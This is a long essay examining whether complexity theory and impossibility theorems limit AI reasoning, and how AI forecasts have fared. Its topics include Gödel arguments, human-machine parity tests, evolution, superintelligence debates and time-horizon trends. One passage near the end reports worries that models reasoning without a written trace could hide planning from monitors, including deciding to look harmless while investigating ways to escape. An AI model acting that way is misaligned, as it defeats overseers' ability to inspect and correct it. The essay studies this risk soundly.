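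Zenil also argues that a closed loop cannot become more intelligent because processing data cannot add information about the source of the data. The principle is correct, but it does not account for computation. The rules of chess already determine the best move in every position, so working out good moves adds no information in this sense, but a player who has worked them out plays far better than one who only knows the rules.

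A Web Directions essay cites a blog post about Zenil's paper titled "AI Cannot Self Improve and Math behind PROVES IT!". The essay contrasts this title with Zenil's own statement of the theorem's scope, and points out that AlphaZero improved through self-play because the rules of Go determine who wins. The paper's subtitle, "The Singularity Is Not Near Without Symbolic Model Synthesis", also goes well beyond what Zenil proved.

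### What a valid proof would need

Researchers do have sound proofs that particular things are hard to learn. *The subset parity learning problem*, a forum post, describes one example as a game. Player A secretly picks some of $n$ bit positions, and each string is labeled "even" or "odd" by the number of 1s in those positions. If the secret positions are the first, second and fourth, the string 10110 has two 1s there, so its label is "even". Player B chooses a network and a training method that adjusts weights in small steps. With only polynomially many examples and training steps, player B will almost certainly fail to learn the labeling rule when $n$ is large.

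This result specifies the learning task, how player A generates the examples, and the kind of learner it limits. The kind of learner matters because each example is a linear equation in arithmetic modulo 2, so a program that solves linear equations can find the secret positions from slightly more than $n$ examples. For 100 bits, it needs about 110 examples and a fraction of a second. A model that can write and run such a program does not face the same limit as a network that has to learn the answer through its weights.

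A proof that human-level AI cannot be learned would need a mathematical description of human behaviour, or at least a proof that human behaviour has some property that makes it hard to learn. It would also have to cover the methods and resources developers use, including inductive biases, written reasoning, code and external checkers. Its standard of success would have to be one that existing systems don't already meet. To support a prediction about the next few decades, it would need to give the number of examples and computing steps that learning would take, which NP-hardness does not provide. It would have to be consistent with evolution having produced human minds.

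One can test a proposed proof by replacing human behaviour with something machines have already learned. If the argument still works, it must contain a mistake or prove something weaker than its stated conclusion.

Guerzhoy thinks a proof that human-level AI cannot be learned is conceivable, but he considers the lack of a precise definition of "human-like" a fundamental barrier. He doesn't claim to have proved that machines can learn human-level abilities. In his taxonomy, he suggests that if anyone ever demonstrates a system with human-level language, the demonstration will probably come before a formal proof that such a system is possible.

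## The same limits applied to human reasoners

Arguments from impossibility theorems often compare machines to a reasoner that never fails, but people fail too. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) considered the objection that Gödel's theorem and the halting problem limit what any machine can do. He replied that each particular machine has limits, but that nobody had proved the human intellect is free of them.

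This reply suggests a parity test, where "parity" means equal treatment and has nothing to do with strings of bits. The test is to take an argument from a theorem to the conclusion that AI cannot reason, and replace the machine with a person. If all the premises are still true, the argument also shows that people cannot reason, so it must contain a mistake. If a premise becomes false, the argument depends on a particular difference between people and machines, and one can look for evidence of that difference.

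For example, people make plans even though planning is PSPACE-complete and brains have finite resources. Computers have finite resources too, but this would show that AI cannot plan only if being able to plan meant being able to solve every planning problem, which nobody can do.

Mole (2025) explains in *Computational Complexity* that theorems about all computers apply to brains under two assumptions. The Church–Turing thesis holds that a Turing machine can model the information processing in any physically possible system. The Cobham–Edmonds thesis adds that no such system is exponentially faster than a Turing machine. Quantum computers are the most likely exception, but Mole considers the brain too large and too warm for quantum effects to matter. Theorems about a single design, such as the one that places transformers in TC0, do not apply to brains, so one can only ask whether people have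 similar limits under similar conditions.

### Finite memory and nested clauses

In the 1960s, linguists dealt with a similar problem in English grammar, which lets a speaker put one clause inside another without limit. Noam Chomsky and the psychologist George Miller gave the example "The rat the cat the dog chased killed ate the malt", which means that the dog chased the cat, the cat killed the rat, and the rat ate the malt. The sentence is grammatical, but most people cannot follow it.

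Every reader provably has a limit on how deeply nested a sentence they can check. Suppose each noun is singular or plural and its verb has to match. After $k$ nested nouns, the reader has to remember $k$ such facts, which can come in $2^k$ combinations. A reader whose memory has only 1,000 possible states must confuse two combinations by the tenth noun, since $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, and will misjudge the verbs in one of them. Real brains have vastly more states, but still finitely many, so for each brain some sentence is too deeply nested.

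In 1963, Miller and Chomsky concluded that speakers cannot use all of the grammar they know because their memories are finite. Chomsky later called this knowledge "competence" and its use "performance". In 2007, Fred Karlsson reported that clauses nested in the middle of other clauses go at most three deep in written texts from several European languages, and almost never more than one deep in speech. Few people would conclude from this that speakers of these languages don't know their grammar.

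Some failures show a lack of knowledge. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) contrasts struggling with a long English sentence with hearing Mandarin without having learned it, and only the second shows that the listener doesn't know the language. To tell such cases apart, researchers remove the suspected obstacle and test again. Babies drop toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at objects that seem to float, so they expect things to fall. To test whether chimpanzees failed to learn language only because they could not make the sounds, psychologists taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky, who learned some words but never the grammar.

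*Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes a similar test with nested clauses. Yair Lakretz and colleagues had found that people handled the hardest sentences better than language models did, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen gave larger models a short prompt with a few examples, they did as well as the people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had seen. He also reanalysed the human data and found that people may have been no better than chance on the hardest sentences at first.

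This kind of reasoning can also excuse too much. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell found that language models did worse at letter puzzles such as "ABC is to ABE as MNO is to what?" when the alphabet was scrambled. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which models do badly without a tool. Millière and Rathkopf treat the counting as an obstacle separate from the ability being tested. A sceptic could reasonably answer that keeping track of positions is part of that ability. No theorem can settle this dispute, because it is about what to count as the ability.

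### Comparing like with like

People also do much better at calculation when they can write things down or use a computer, so a fair comparison has to give people and AI systems similar resources.

| Person | Language model | Where intermediate results go | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental arithmetic | One forward pass | Working memory; the network's internal numbers | Few items in mind at once; a fixed number of layers |
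| Pencil and paper | Reasoning trace | The page; the written tokens | Time or token budget, and slips |
| A computer | Code and other tools | The computer's memory | Choosing a method and stating the problem correctly |

Sceptics sometimes compare a person who has paper with a model that has to answer immediately. GPT-4 multiplied far better when it wrote out its steps, and most people would also do far better with paper. Enthusiasts can make the opposite mistake by comparing a model that runs code with a person who has only a pencil.

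Mental arithmetic is the loosest match to a forward pass. In 1982, Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard pointed out that neurons take a few milliseconds to respond, while people can recognise a picture in about half a second. The brain therefore has time for only about 100 sequential steps, so recognising a picture must be a shallow, highly parallel computation. A person who keeps thinking gets more steps, while the depth of a forward pass is fixed. But the network can refer to the whole prompt at any time, while a person doing mental arithmetic has to remember the numbers.

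A fair comparison would also help in interpreting the Apple study, which did not test people on its puzzles. Psychologists have used the Tower of Hanoi for decades, but mostly with three to five disks. A rough estimate for larger puzzles can use the error rate of about 3 in 1,000 that Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann's 1983 handbook on human error in nuclear power plants often uses for routine actions. At that rate, someone who made independent errors and never corrected them would solve eight disks 46% of the time, nine disks 22% and ten disks 5%. This person's accuracy would collapse about one disk later than DeepSeek-R1's.

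The estimate doesn't account for people noticing their mistakes. Someone moving real disks can see when a larger one is about to go on a smaller one, whereas the models had to write their moves without a board. An experiment that gave people and models the same instructions, the same written format and the same chance to check their work would be more informative than either the Apple results or this calculation.

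Firestone recommends putting human limits on machines, putting machine limits on people, and adapting the task to each when the same task would be unfair. For example, one image-recognition program, which had to pick from a fixed list of labels, gave a meaningless pattern the absurd-looking label "crossword puzzle". When Zhenglong Zhou and Firestone asked people to choose from such labels, the people agreed with the machine's choices more often than chance.

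Other differences held up under the same scrutiny. Junkyung Kim and colleagues found that nine image-recognition networks were at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same, a task people find trivial. Neither poor vision nor an unfair choice of answers could explain this. Kim and colleagues described it as a fundamental inability of feedforward networks, but in 2021 Christina Funke and colleagues trained a larger feedforward network that got such problems right more than 90% of the time. It did worse when it had few examples to learn from. So networks can do the task, but they learn it more slowly than people.

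### Theories that make thinking intractable

Cognitive scientists have used complexity theory since the 1990s, usually to test theories of the mind. Many of these theories hold that people compute some function, such as the most probable explanation of what they see or the action with the best expected outcome. If the function is NP-hard, a brain cannot compute it quickly for every input unless P = NP. Marcello Frixione argued in 2001 that theorists should therefore attribute to people only functions that a brain could feasibly compute, and van Rooij's *The Tractable Cognition Thesis* (2008) argued the same.

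Here the theorem counts against the theory, because people do manage to see and act. Theorists sometimes reply that people compute the intractable function with heuristics, quick rules that usually work. Van Rooij, Wright and Wareham reject this defence. A quick rule that always gave the right answer would make the function tractable. If the rule sometimes gives a different answer, people are not computing the function the theory describes, and the theory needs revising.

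One way to revise it is to restrict the inputs. In her 2003 thesis, *Tractable Cognition*, van Rooij compares two standards for what a mind can compute. The stricter one requires polynomial time. The other requires only "fixed-parameter tractability", which means that the time is at most

$$f(k) \cdot n^c$$

where $n$ is the size of the input, $c$ is a constant and $k$ measures some feature of the input that stays small in practice. The function $f$ may grow exponentially.

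One can check whether $n$ statements about $k$ yes-or-no facts are consistent by testing them against all $2^k$ combinations of answers. With 1,000 statements and seven facts, this takes at most 128,000 checks. With 60 facts, it can take about $10^{21}$. The general problem is NP-hard, but someone who considers only seven facts at a time never faces the large cases that make it hard. *A Note on Tractability and Artificial Intelligence* (Besold and Robere, 2013) extends this idea to AI, since AI systems also have limited resources.

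Mole adds the example of Tetris. It is NP-hard even to estimate how many lines a player could complete with a given sequence of blocks, but nobody concludes from this that people cannot play Tetris. The proof uses sequences that encode logic puzzles, so we can infer little from it about the random sequences that players get.

Jerry Fodor's argument from the frame problem also began with what people can do. When someone learns that the fridge door was open all night, they reconsider the milk and perhaps the electricity bill, but not the capital of France. In his 2000 book *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way*, Fodor argued that any belief might be relevant to any other, so a computer that works through small pieces of information cannot tell which beliefs to reconsider without an unmanageable search. He concluded that the computational theory of mind leaves out an important part of human thought.

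If the argument shows that computers cannot think, then either the brain is not a computer of that kind or people don't fully solve the frame problem. Fodor leaned toward the first option. The second is at least as plausible, since people often overlook relevant facts. It would also mean that a computer could think without fully solving the problem.

### Gödel and the mathematicians

The best-known attempt to show that a theorem limits machines but not people comes from the philosopher John Lucas, who published it in 1961, and from Roger Penrose, who developed it in two books. It uses Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. Take any consistent formal system $F$ that includes basic arithmetic and in which a program can check proofs. Gödel showed how to write a sentence $G$ that is true exactly when $F$ cannot prove it. If $F$ is consistent, it cannot prove $G$, so $G$ is true. The argument then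 has four steps:

1. Suppose that a program $F$ can prove exactly what a human mathematician can prove.
2. $F$ cannot prove its own sentence $G$.
3. The mathematician can see that $G$ is true.
4. So the mathematician can do something $F$ cannot, which contradicts the supposition.

The standard reply, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam made in 1960, concerns step 3. The mathematician can prove only that if $F$ is consistent, then $G$ is true, and $F$ can prove that too. To conclude that $G$ is true, the mathematician would also have to know that $F$ is consistent, which nobody could expect to establish for a program complex enough to match all of a mathematician's abilities. Even experts can be wrong about the consistency of much simpler systems. Gottlob Frege based arithmetic on axioms that he considered evident, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed him that they led to a contradiction.

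People also make mistakes, and Gödel's theorem concerns only consistent systems. Turing recognized this before Lucas wrote. In a 1948 report, quoted in Copeland's *The Mathematical Objection*, Turing wrote that the objection applies only if one is not willing "to tolerate an occasional wrong result". A year earlier, according to KubeDojo's *The Imitation Game*, he had told the London Mathematical Society that a machine expected to be infallible cannot also be intelligent, and had asked for "fair play" for machines.

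In 1962, C. H. Whiteley proposed a sentence that limits Lucas roughly as $G$ limits $F$: "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself. So he cannot consistently assert it, which makes it true, and everyone else can say so. This is a real limit on Lucas, but it does not suggest that he cannot think.

*Paradigms for computation* quotes Penrose's conclusion that mathematicians are "not using a knowably sound calculation procedure". That could well be true, but they might still use a procedure that sometimes errs, or a sound one that nobody can prove sound, and a computer could run either. Penrose thinks that mathematicians' errors are correctable and don't affect the principle, and he suggests that the brain uses physical processes that no computer can simulate. If it does, the Church–Turing thesis would be false and the parity test would fail,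 but nobody has found such a process.

In a 1951 lecture, Gödel concluded more cautiously that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical problems that people can never solve. He hoped the first was true but did not claim that his theorem proved it.

### What evolution's success implies

Human minds are also evidence about whether a process can produce minds. Guerzhoy considers someone who believes that people are physical systems, that no physical process can tractably produce human-level language, and that P differs from NP. Evolution did produce human-level language, so this person has to believe that an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth. We would observe such an event however rare it was, because observers exist only on planets where it happened. Guerzhoy thinks it is easier to doubt that P differs from NP.

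There is a simpler way out, which is that the problem in the theorem may not be the one evolution solved. Three of the researchers behind the Ingenia theorem had earlier proved a similar theorem about evolution. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020), in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, examine theories in which evolution gave people fast ways of thinking, such as simple rules of thumb or specialised modules. They describe evolution's task as finding a mind $C$ from a given class that satisfies

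$$\frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} m\big(C(p(s)),\, s\big) \;\ge\; v_{\min}$$

Here $S$ is a set of situations, $p(s)$ is how the creature perceives situation $s$, and $m$ scores, from 0 to 1, the action that $C$ chooses. The creature's average score must be at least $v_{\min}$.

Rich and colleagues prove that this is NP-hard for minds made of simple rules or modules, by turning a known NP-hard problem into an environment that only a suitable mind could adapt to. A mind that tries every possible action and picks the best would be easy to evolve, because a short program can do that in any environment, but it would be far too slow to use.

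They reject the reply that evolution escapes the result because it is random and undirected. They suspect that evolution is only part of the explanation and that the world is somehow "friendly", meaning that it tends to present problems that creatures can solve. This is a sensible response to a worst-case theorem, and engineers who train AI on human behaviour can give it too. We know that evolution succeeded, and there is no agreement that engineers have, but an argument against the engineers on that basis depends on what they have built so far and not on the theorem.

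The parity test also applies to researchers. Against Professional Philosophy's *Intractability in Cognitive Science* (2025) describes theorems by Rich and others about "Dr Conjectura", a scientist who tries to explain a mind from data about its behaviour and inner workings. The task is NP-hard if the length of the explanation is limited and uncomputable if it isn't, even if the mind is simple. Cognitive scientists still learn things about minds, because they don't need a method that works for every conceivable mind.

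A rough calculation shows that evolution cannot have worked by blind search. About $10^{40}$ cells have lived on Earth. If each had tried a different string of DNA, they could have covered every string of about 66 letters, but the human genome has about three billion. Evolution must have built on partial successes, so the problem had structure that it could use. This does not show that engineers can use the same structure, or do so soon, since they cannot run anything like $10^{40}$ trials.

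### Where people still differ from machines

An argument can fail the parity test and still have a true conclusion. People and current AI systems differ in ways that matter, and the evidence for this comes from observation. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that when a person does something difficult, we can infer that they can do many related things, but this inference is unsafe for machines (Inframethodology's *Performance and Competence* discusses the point). Recent results partly support him, since models that prove famous conjectures still sometimes miscount the mugs in a picture. Critics can also overstate the difference. The philosopher Cameron Buckner, in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, uses the word "anthropofabulation" for judging machines against an exaggerated idea of what people can do.

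People keep learning as they work, but a language model's weights normally stay the same between updates. What the model works out on one job is lost unless the system saves it in notes or its developers train it again. Notes help, but reading about a skill is not always as good as having practised it. Training a network on new material can also make it forget old material, a problem researchers have studied since the 1980s.

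People also need far less language to learn from. A child hears or reads perhaps 100 million words by about age twelve, while GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens, thousands of times as much text. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, since the child also learns by seeing, touching and talking to people, and starts with a brain that evolution shaped. The difference is still relevant to how soon AI will master subjects with little training data.

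Finally, people can pursue a question for years. Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for about seven years, changing his approach several times and repairing a serious gap after he announced the proof. The AI agents that translated his proof into Lean worked for only days and started from a finished proof, so their success is weak evidence about how well AI would do on a question that takes years and has no known route to an answer.

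## What the results imply for forecasts of AI reasoning

A forecast needs a date, an amount or a success rate, and a theorem about ever-longer inputs provides none of these. A forecaster can sometimes work one out by combining the theorem with facts about real systems. Five questions help show when that is possible.

### From a theorem to a forecast

1. Which resource does the theorem limit? It may be total steps, steps that must happen in order, memory, written tokens or training examples.
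2. What does the limit come to at the sizes people care about, with the constants included?
3. Does the whole system, with its traces and tools, have more of that resource than the machine in the theorem?
4. Are the inputs that matter among the hard ones?
5. How well do people do the same task with similar resources?

If a limit still applies after the first four questions, the theorem predicts a failure. The answer to the fifth helps interpret that failure, since a limit that applies equally to people is no reason to expect machines to fall behind them.

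The procedure yields a prediction for a puzzle that Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner described in 1996, which is meant to take a chosen amount of time however many computers one has. The solver squares a starting number, divides by a fixed number $N$ and keeps the remainder, then does the same to the remainder, and so on. With $N = 77$ and a start of 2, the remainders are 4, 16, 25, 9 and then 4 again. When $N$ is the product of two secret primes with hundreds of digits each, a solver who doesn't know the primes has no known way to get the result much faster than by doing all the squarings in order.

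Suppose someone asks a language model for the last three digits after a million squarings modulo a 2,048-bit $N$, and wants the answer in a single token. The constraint is serial depth, and no open reasoning model that Sheffield and colleagues examined can do more than 17,000 steps in sequence before it outputs a token. Each remainder fills 128 numbers of 16 bits each, and combining them two at a time takes seven steps. If the squarings can't be merged, a million of them need at least 7 million steps, about 400 times that limit.

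The model can succeed only if it gets more serial steps, either by writing out intermediate results or by running a program. Writing out the remainders would take more than 200 million tokens, even without the working, but a short program would take a second or two on one processor core. Almost every choice of large primes seems to give a hard instance, so the fourth question doesn't remove the limit. People can't do the calculation in their heads either, and on a computer they need the same second or two. The forecast that models of current design will fail at this in one pass therefore implies nothing about whether AI will fall behind people.

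The calculation gives a number of steps, but converting steps into years is much less certain. In 1999, Rivest published a puzzle that required about 80 trillion squarings and expected it to take 35 years. Bernard Fabrot solved it in 2019 after running a single processor core for about three and a half years, and another team with specialised hardware expected to need two months.

Some other arguments fail completely when tested with the same questions. Finding the shortest delivery round is NP-hard, for example, but that doesn't help to predict whether software will plan rounds much better than an experienced dispatcher. The theorem limits the time needed to find the exact shortest round on every possible map. It doesn't give a time for a van with 120 stops, and programs like the ones Cook's group uses typically solve cases of that size in seconds. A model can run such a program. Real road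 maps also lack the artificial structure that makes the worst cases hard, and a dispatcher working by hand doesn't reliably find the shortest round either.

### What still follows

Long sequential work requires written steps, running time or money. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $40 per million output tokens for the company's new model. At that price, writing out the Held-Karp method for 20 cities, which takes about 450 million tokens, would cost $18,000. Writing a program that does the same work costs a cent or two. Another mode produces tokens up to 2.5 times faster for twice the price, so customers can pay for faster steps even when they can't reduce the number of steps.

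Running a leading AI model can already take substantial time and money. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O’Shei, 2026) cites figures from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Fable 5.2 came first on the company's index, but it took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task and wrote almost four times as many tokens as the median model. Some of those tokens were unnecessary, and many could probably have been written in a different order. But a system that answers long sequential problems immediately and with almost no computation must be using a tool, recalling a stored answer or exploiting a shortcut.

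Accuracy without a trace should also lag on such work, and so far it has. With traces and tools, the length of software tasks that models can complete has recently doubled about every four months. Ward, Gould and Woodruff estimate in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that without a trace it doubled roughly every year. If both trends continued, the ratio between the two lengths would quadruple every year, because the first would grow eightfold and the second twofold.

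GPT-6 Astra then rose above the slower trend. In June 2026, Ward and colleagues had predicted that the time horizon of models without a reasoning trace would exceed seven minutes by 2028, and estimated that it would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. By September, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* put Astra's between eight minutes and an hour. The jump was smaller at 80% reliability, where the same method gives about a minute and a half.

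The jump from three minutes to around 19 may also be a smaller advance than a sixfold increase suggests. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 software tasks and 26 models and found that tasks hardly get more difficult for AI as the human time rises from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, and Astra's whole rise falls within the easier range. Fithian studied agents that can write and use tools, so his curve may not apply to answers given without a reasoning trace, but it is a reason not to extrapolate from the jump.

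Astra shows that limits tied to a model's design can disappear when the design changes. Forecasters should therefore expect sudden changes when developers adopt looped or recurrent designs, particularly on tasks with many dependent steps. Between GPT-5.5 and Astra, scores without a reasoning trace rose from 63% to 100% on chains of look-ups and from 44% to 100% on a test of causal reasoning. Sudoku scores rose only from 25% to 31%, so the extra depth did not help equally on all tasks.

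Ward and colleagues warn that monitors could not easily catch dangerous planning in a model that reasons at length without writing. One commenter on the Astra estimates thought that even four minutes of hidden thought is enough for a person to decide to look harmless while investigating ways to escape. Another replied that 15 to 60 minutes is too little for ambitious long-term plans if companies monitor their models competently, but found the trend extremely concerning. Both treated human minutes as a measure of planning, but the tests did not examine planning directly. The complexity results support the narrower conclusion that long sequential reasoning can be inspected, in text or a tool's log, only while hidden depth stays small.

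The last prediction is that if a problem is hard on typical inputs, and not just on rare ones, no system of any design will solve it reliably at sizes beyond its resources. The main practical examples are problems used in cryptography, which are conjectured to be hard in this way. It is difficult to know which problems really are, and in 2026 AI systems overturned some beliefs about that.

### The dispute over superintelligence

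Some writers, including Ramez Naam in two posts that *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes at length, argue that complexity theory also limits how far AI can surpass people. Naam supposed that designing intelligence is an $N^2$ problem. A system twice as intelligent as the team that built it could put in twice the effort, but its successor would have only $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ times the team's intelligence, or about 70% of the system's own. So each generation would be less intelligent than the last.

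The essay, by the writer Gwern Branwen, replies that a system could always match itself by copying itself. It also points out that Naam held the amount of computation fixed. A small model shows how much this matters. Suppose that reaching level $x$ takes $x^2$ units of research in total, and that a system at level $x$ does $C \cdot x$ units a year, where $C$ is the amount of computing power. Then

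$$\frac{d(x^2)}{dt} = C x \quad\text{so}\quad \frac{dx}{dt} = \frac{C}{2}$$

With $C = 1$, the level rises by half a unit every year, without exploding or reaching a ceiling. If computing power doubles every year, the level eventually doubles every year too. Whether the growth counts as an intelligence explosion depends mostly on how fast computing power grows, which no complexity class determines.

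Gwern also reconstructs the general argument as a chain of premises, all of which he thinks are questionable or false. Most tasks an intelligent agent faces are in hard complexity classes, so agents can solve only small instances of them. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger instances than its rivals, which brings slightly greater rewards that make little difference in the long run.

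He disputes the premise about sizes partly because big-O notation omits constant factors. Better code, special hardware and more computers can all make one agent far faster than another with the same asymptotic limits, but the benefit depends on the problem. With a million times the computing power, a method that takes $n^2$ steps can handle inputs 1,000 times as long, but one that takes $2^n$ steps can handle inputs only about 20 items longer. So Naam is right that extra hardware helps little when the number of steps grows exponentially on the inputs that matter. Outside cryptography, though, agents can usually accept an approximate answer or use the structure of ordinary inputs.

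Gwern's strongest point is that a small advantage can have a large effect. He compares Magnus Carlsen's peak chess rating of 2,882 with 3,358 for the best program of 2016. The rating formula gives the program an expected score of about 94% per game. If that were its chance of winning each game, it would win a five-game match 99.8% of the time. Another of his examples is shipping. If a company earns 3% on its revenue and better planning cuts its costs by 1.5%, its profit rises by almost half. Neither the program nor the company has to solve a much larger problem than its rivals do.

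He adds that AI has advantages unrelated to algorithms. Training a human Go champion takes more than 15 years, but anyone with the hardware can copy a Go program. Even if no AI were ever more intelligent than a person, a world with billions of cheap copies of capable minds would be very different.

In Pebblebed's *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, Keith Adams, who worked at Facebook's AI research lab from its early days, objects to people who want to halt AI research because a superintelligence might kill everyone. He argues that they rely on intuitions about intelligence, which has no mathematical definition, so nobody can prove theorems about it or calculate its limits. Hardness does have a definition, he says, and it applies to every possible solver, however clever. Adams proposes using hard problems to build barriers around AI, as cryptographers do against attackers.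 He also expects naturally occurring hard problems to limit AI systems, just as they limit people.

Adams is right that a barrier based on computational hardness doesn't depend on guessing how clever an opponent will be, which is a good reason to protect important systems with strong cryptography. He admits that he has no exact way to turn cryptography into AI safety. But his examples of hard problems are the travelling salesman, logical satisfiability and the knapsack problem, which are all hard in the worst case but often manageable in practice, so a barrier built on them would be unreliable. A barrier needs average-case hardness, which rests on conjectures.

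His argument also proves less about natural barriers than he wants. All people face the same hard problems, yet some individuals, companies and states gain enormous power over others. Scott Aaronson, whom Gwern quotes, made the same point about machines. To defeat humanity, they would only need better imperfect heuristics than people have, not the ability to solve arbitrary NP problems. *10 quick takes about AGI* predicts that some codes would defeat even a superintelligence, but argues that this probably would not protect anyone, since the superintelligence could attack the computer or its owner instead.

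Hardness results rule out omnipotent AI, as Gwern accepts, but they allow for systems far more capable than people. Adams could still be right that the danger is exaggerated, but he would have to argue this from evidence about what AI systems can do in the world rather than from the theorems.

The philosopher David Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, gives better reasons to doubt runaway growth, and they don't depend on complexity classes. Good ideas become harder to find as a field uses up the easy ones. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, computer chips kept improving at their usual pace only because companies added enough researchers and money to offset an eighteen-fold fall in research productivity. Thorstad argues that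 the difficulty comes from the problems themselves, so AI systems doing research would face it too.

He also expects bottlenecks. If a process has ten equally long parts and nine become instantaneous, the whole becomes only ten times faster. A process can become twice as fast only if the parts that speed up originally took at least half of the time.

Measurements can test both ideas. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. This is evidence against Thorstad's view in the near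 term, though his argument is mainly about growth by many orders of magnitude. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR reached its estimate.

### How the forecasts have fared

The following limits are among the best known from 2023 to 2025. Some rested on theorems, and others on experiments that people took as signs of a permanent barrier.

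| Limit that people asserted | Later result |
|---|---|
| 2023: transformers may be inherently limited at tasks like long multiplication | By February 2025, o3-mini multiplied numbers of up to about 13 digits well |
| 2024: language models cannot plan on their own | In 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 planning problems without tools, and a champion planning program solved 234 |
| 2024: fixed computation per token makes reasoning primitive | Partly true of a single pass (Astra solves 31% of sudokus without a trace), but not of models that write traces |
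| January 2025: a "hard limit" on combining facts | Astra follows chains of ten look-ups with perfect accuracy in one pass |
| June 2025: "fundamental barriers" behind the collapse on the Tower of Hanoi | Five months later, a system that knew the strategy and voted on each move solved 20 disks without an error |
| 2025: agents cannot do tasks beyond a certain complexity | In September 2026, agents translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean |

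Only the claim about fixed computation is still partly true, and it applies only to a single pass. These are selected famous claims, so they don't show how often sceptics are wrong in general. Several of them rested on experiments that were sound at the time. In each case the mistake was to treat a model's failure, or a proven limit of one component, as a limit on later systems.

Forecasters who used no theorems also tended to underestimate AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. His own predictions were more optimistic than most, but several were still far too low.

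| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Software tasks that models complete 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
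| AI solves a major open mathematics problem | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

The survey behind the last row dates from December 2024, and the result is OpenAI's proof about the Navier-Stokes equations. Todd himself had given a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict such progress. Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

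Todd gives two reasons for his errors. He did not know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how scores rise. On a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%, so progress can be rapid while scores are still low. Sceptics who took a score near zero as evidence of a limit made a similar mistake.

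Some forecasts were accurate or too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median prediction of 40% on FrontierMath for the end of 2025, and the actual result was 40.7%. Forecasters were also close on some other tests but underestimated progress on a test of hacking skills by 20 percentage points. Todd found that the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

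Task-length measurements are the closest thing to an ongoing test of claims about AI reasoning. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a horizon does not measure how long the AI works and covers only tasks that can't easily be split up. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as one-hour tasks, while debugging a system in which each repair reveals a new fault can be a single task of many hours. Growth in the horizon is therefore evidence that models with traces and tools can complete longer stretches of connected work.

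In January 2026, Cotra predicted that AI models would reach a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year, meaning that they would complete tasks of that length half the time (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). About a month later, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from about five hours for the previous model. The uncertainty range was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR's test contained few tasks that long. Since May, METR has warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

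The growth rate of AI time horizons is easier to establish than their level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reports that allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times changes the doubling time by less than 10%. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if those times were systematically off. If horizons double every four months, an error of that size shifts the date at which models reach a given horizon by about five months.

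METR's latest update tries to extend the range of tasks by including much longer and more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Some are still improving exponentially, but Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports two failures of judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

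No theorem predicted that pattern. Proving theorems is hard in general, yet models now do it extremely well. Designing a useful evaluation has no known complexity class. Training is a likelier explanation, because developers can automatically check whether a program runs or a proof is valid and reward the model accordingly, but a good research direction may take months to recognise.

### Slower effects without a theorem

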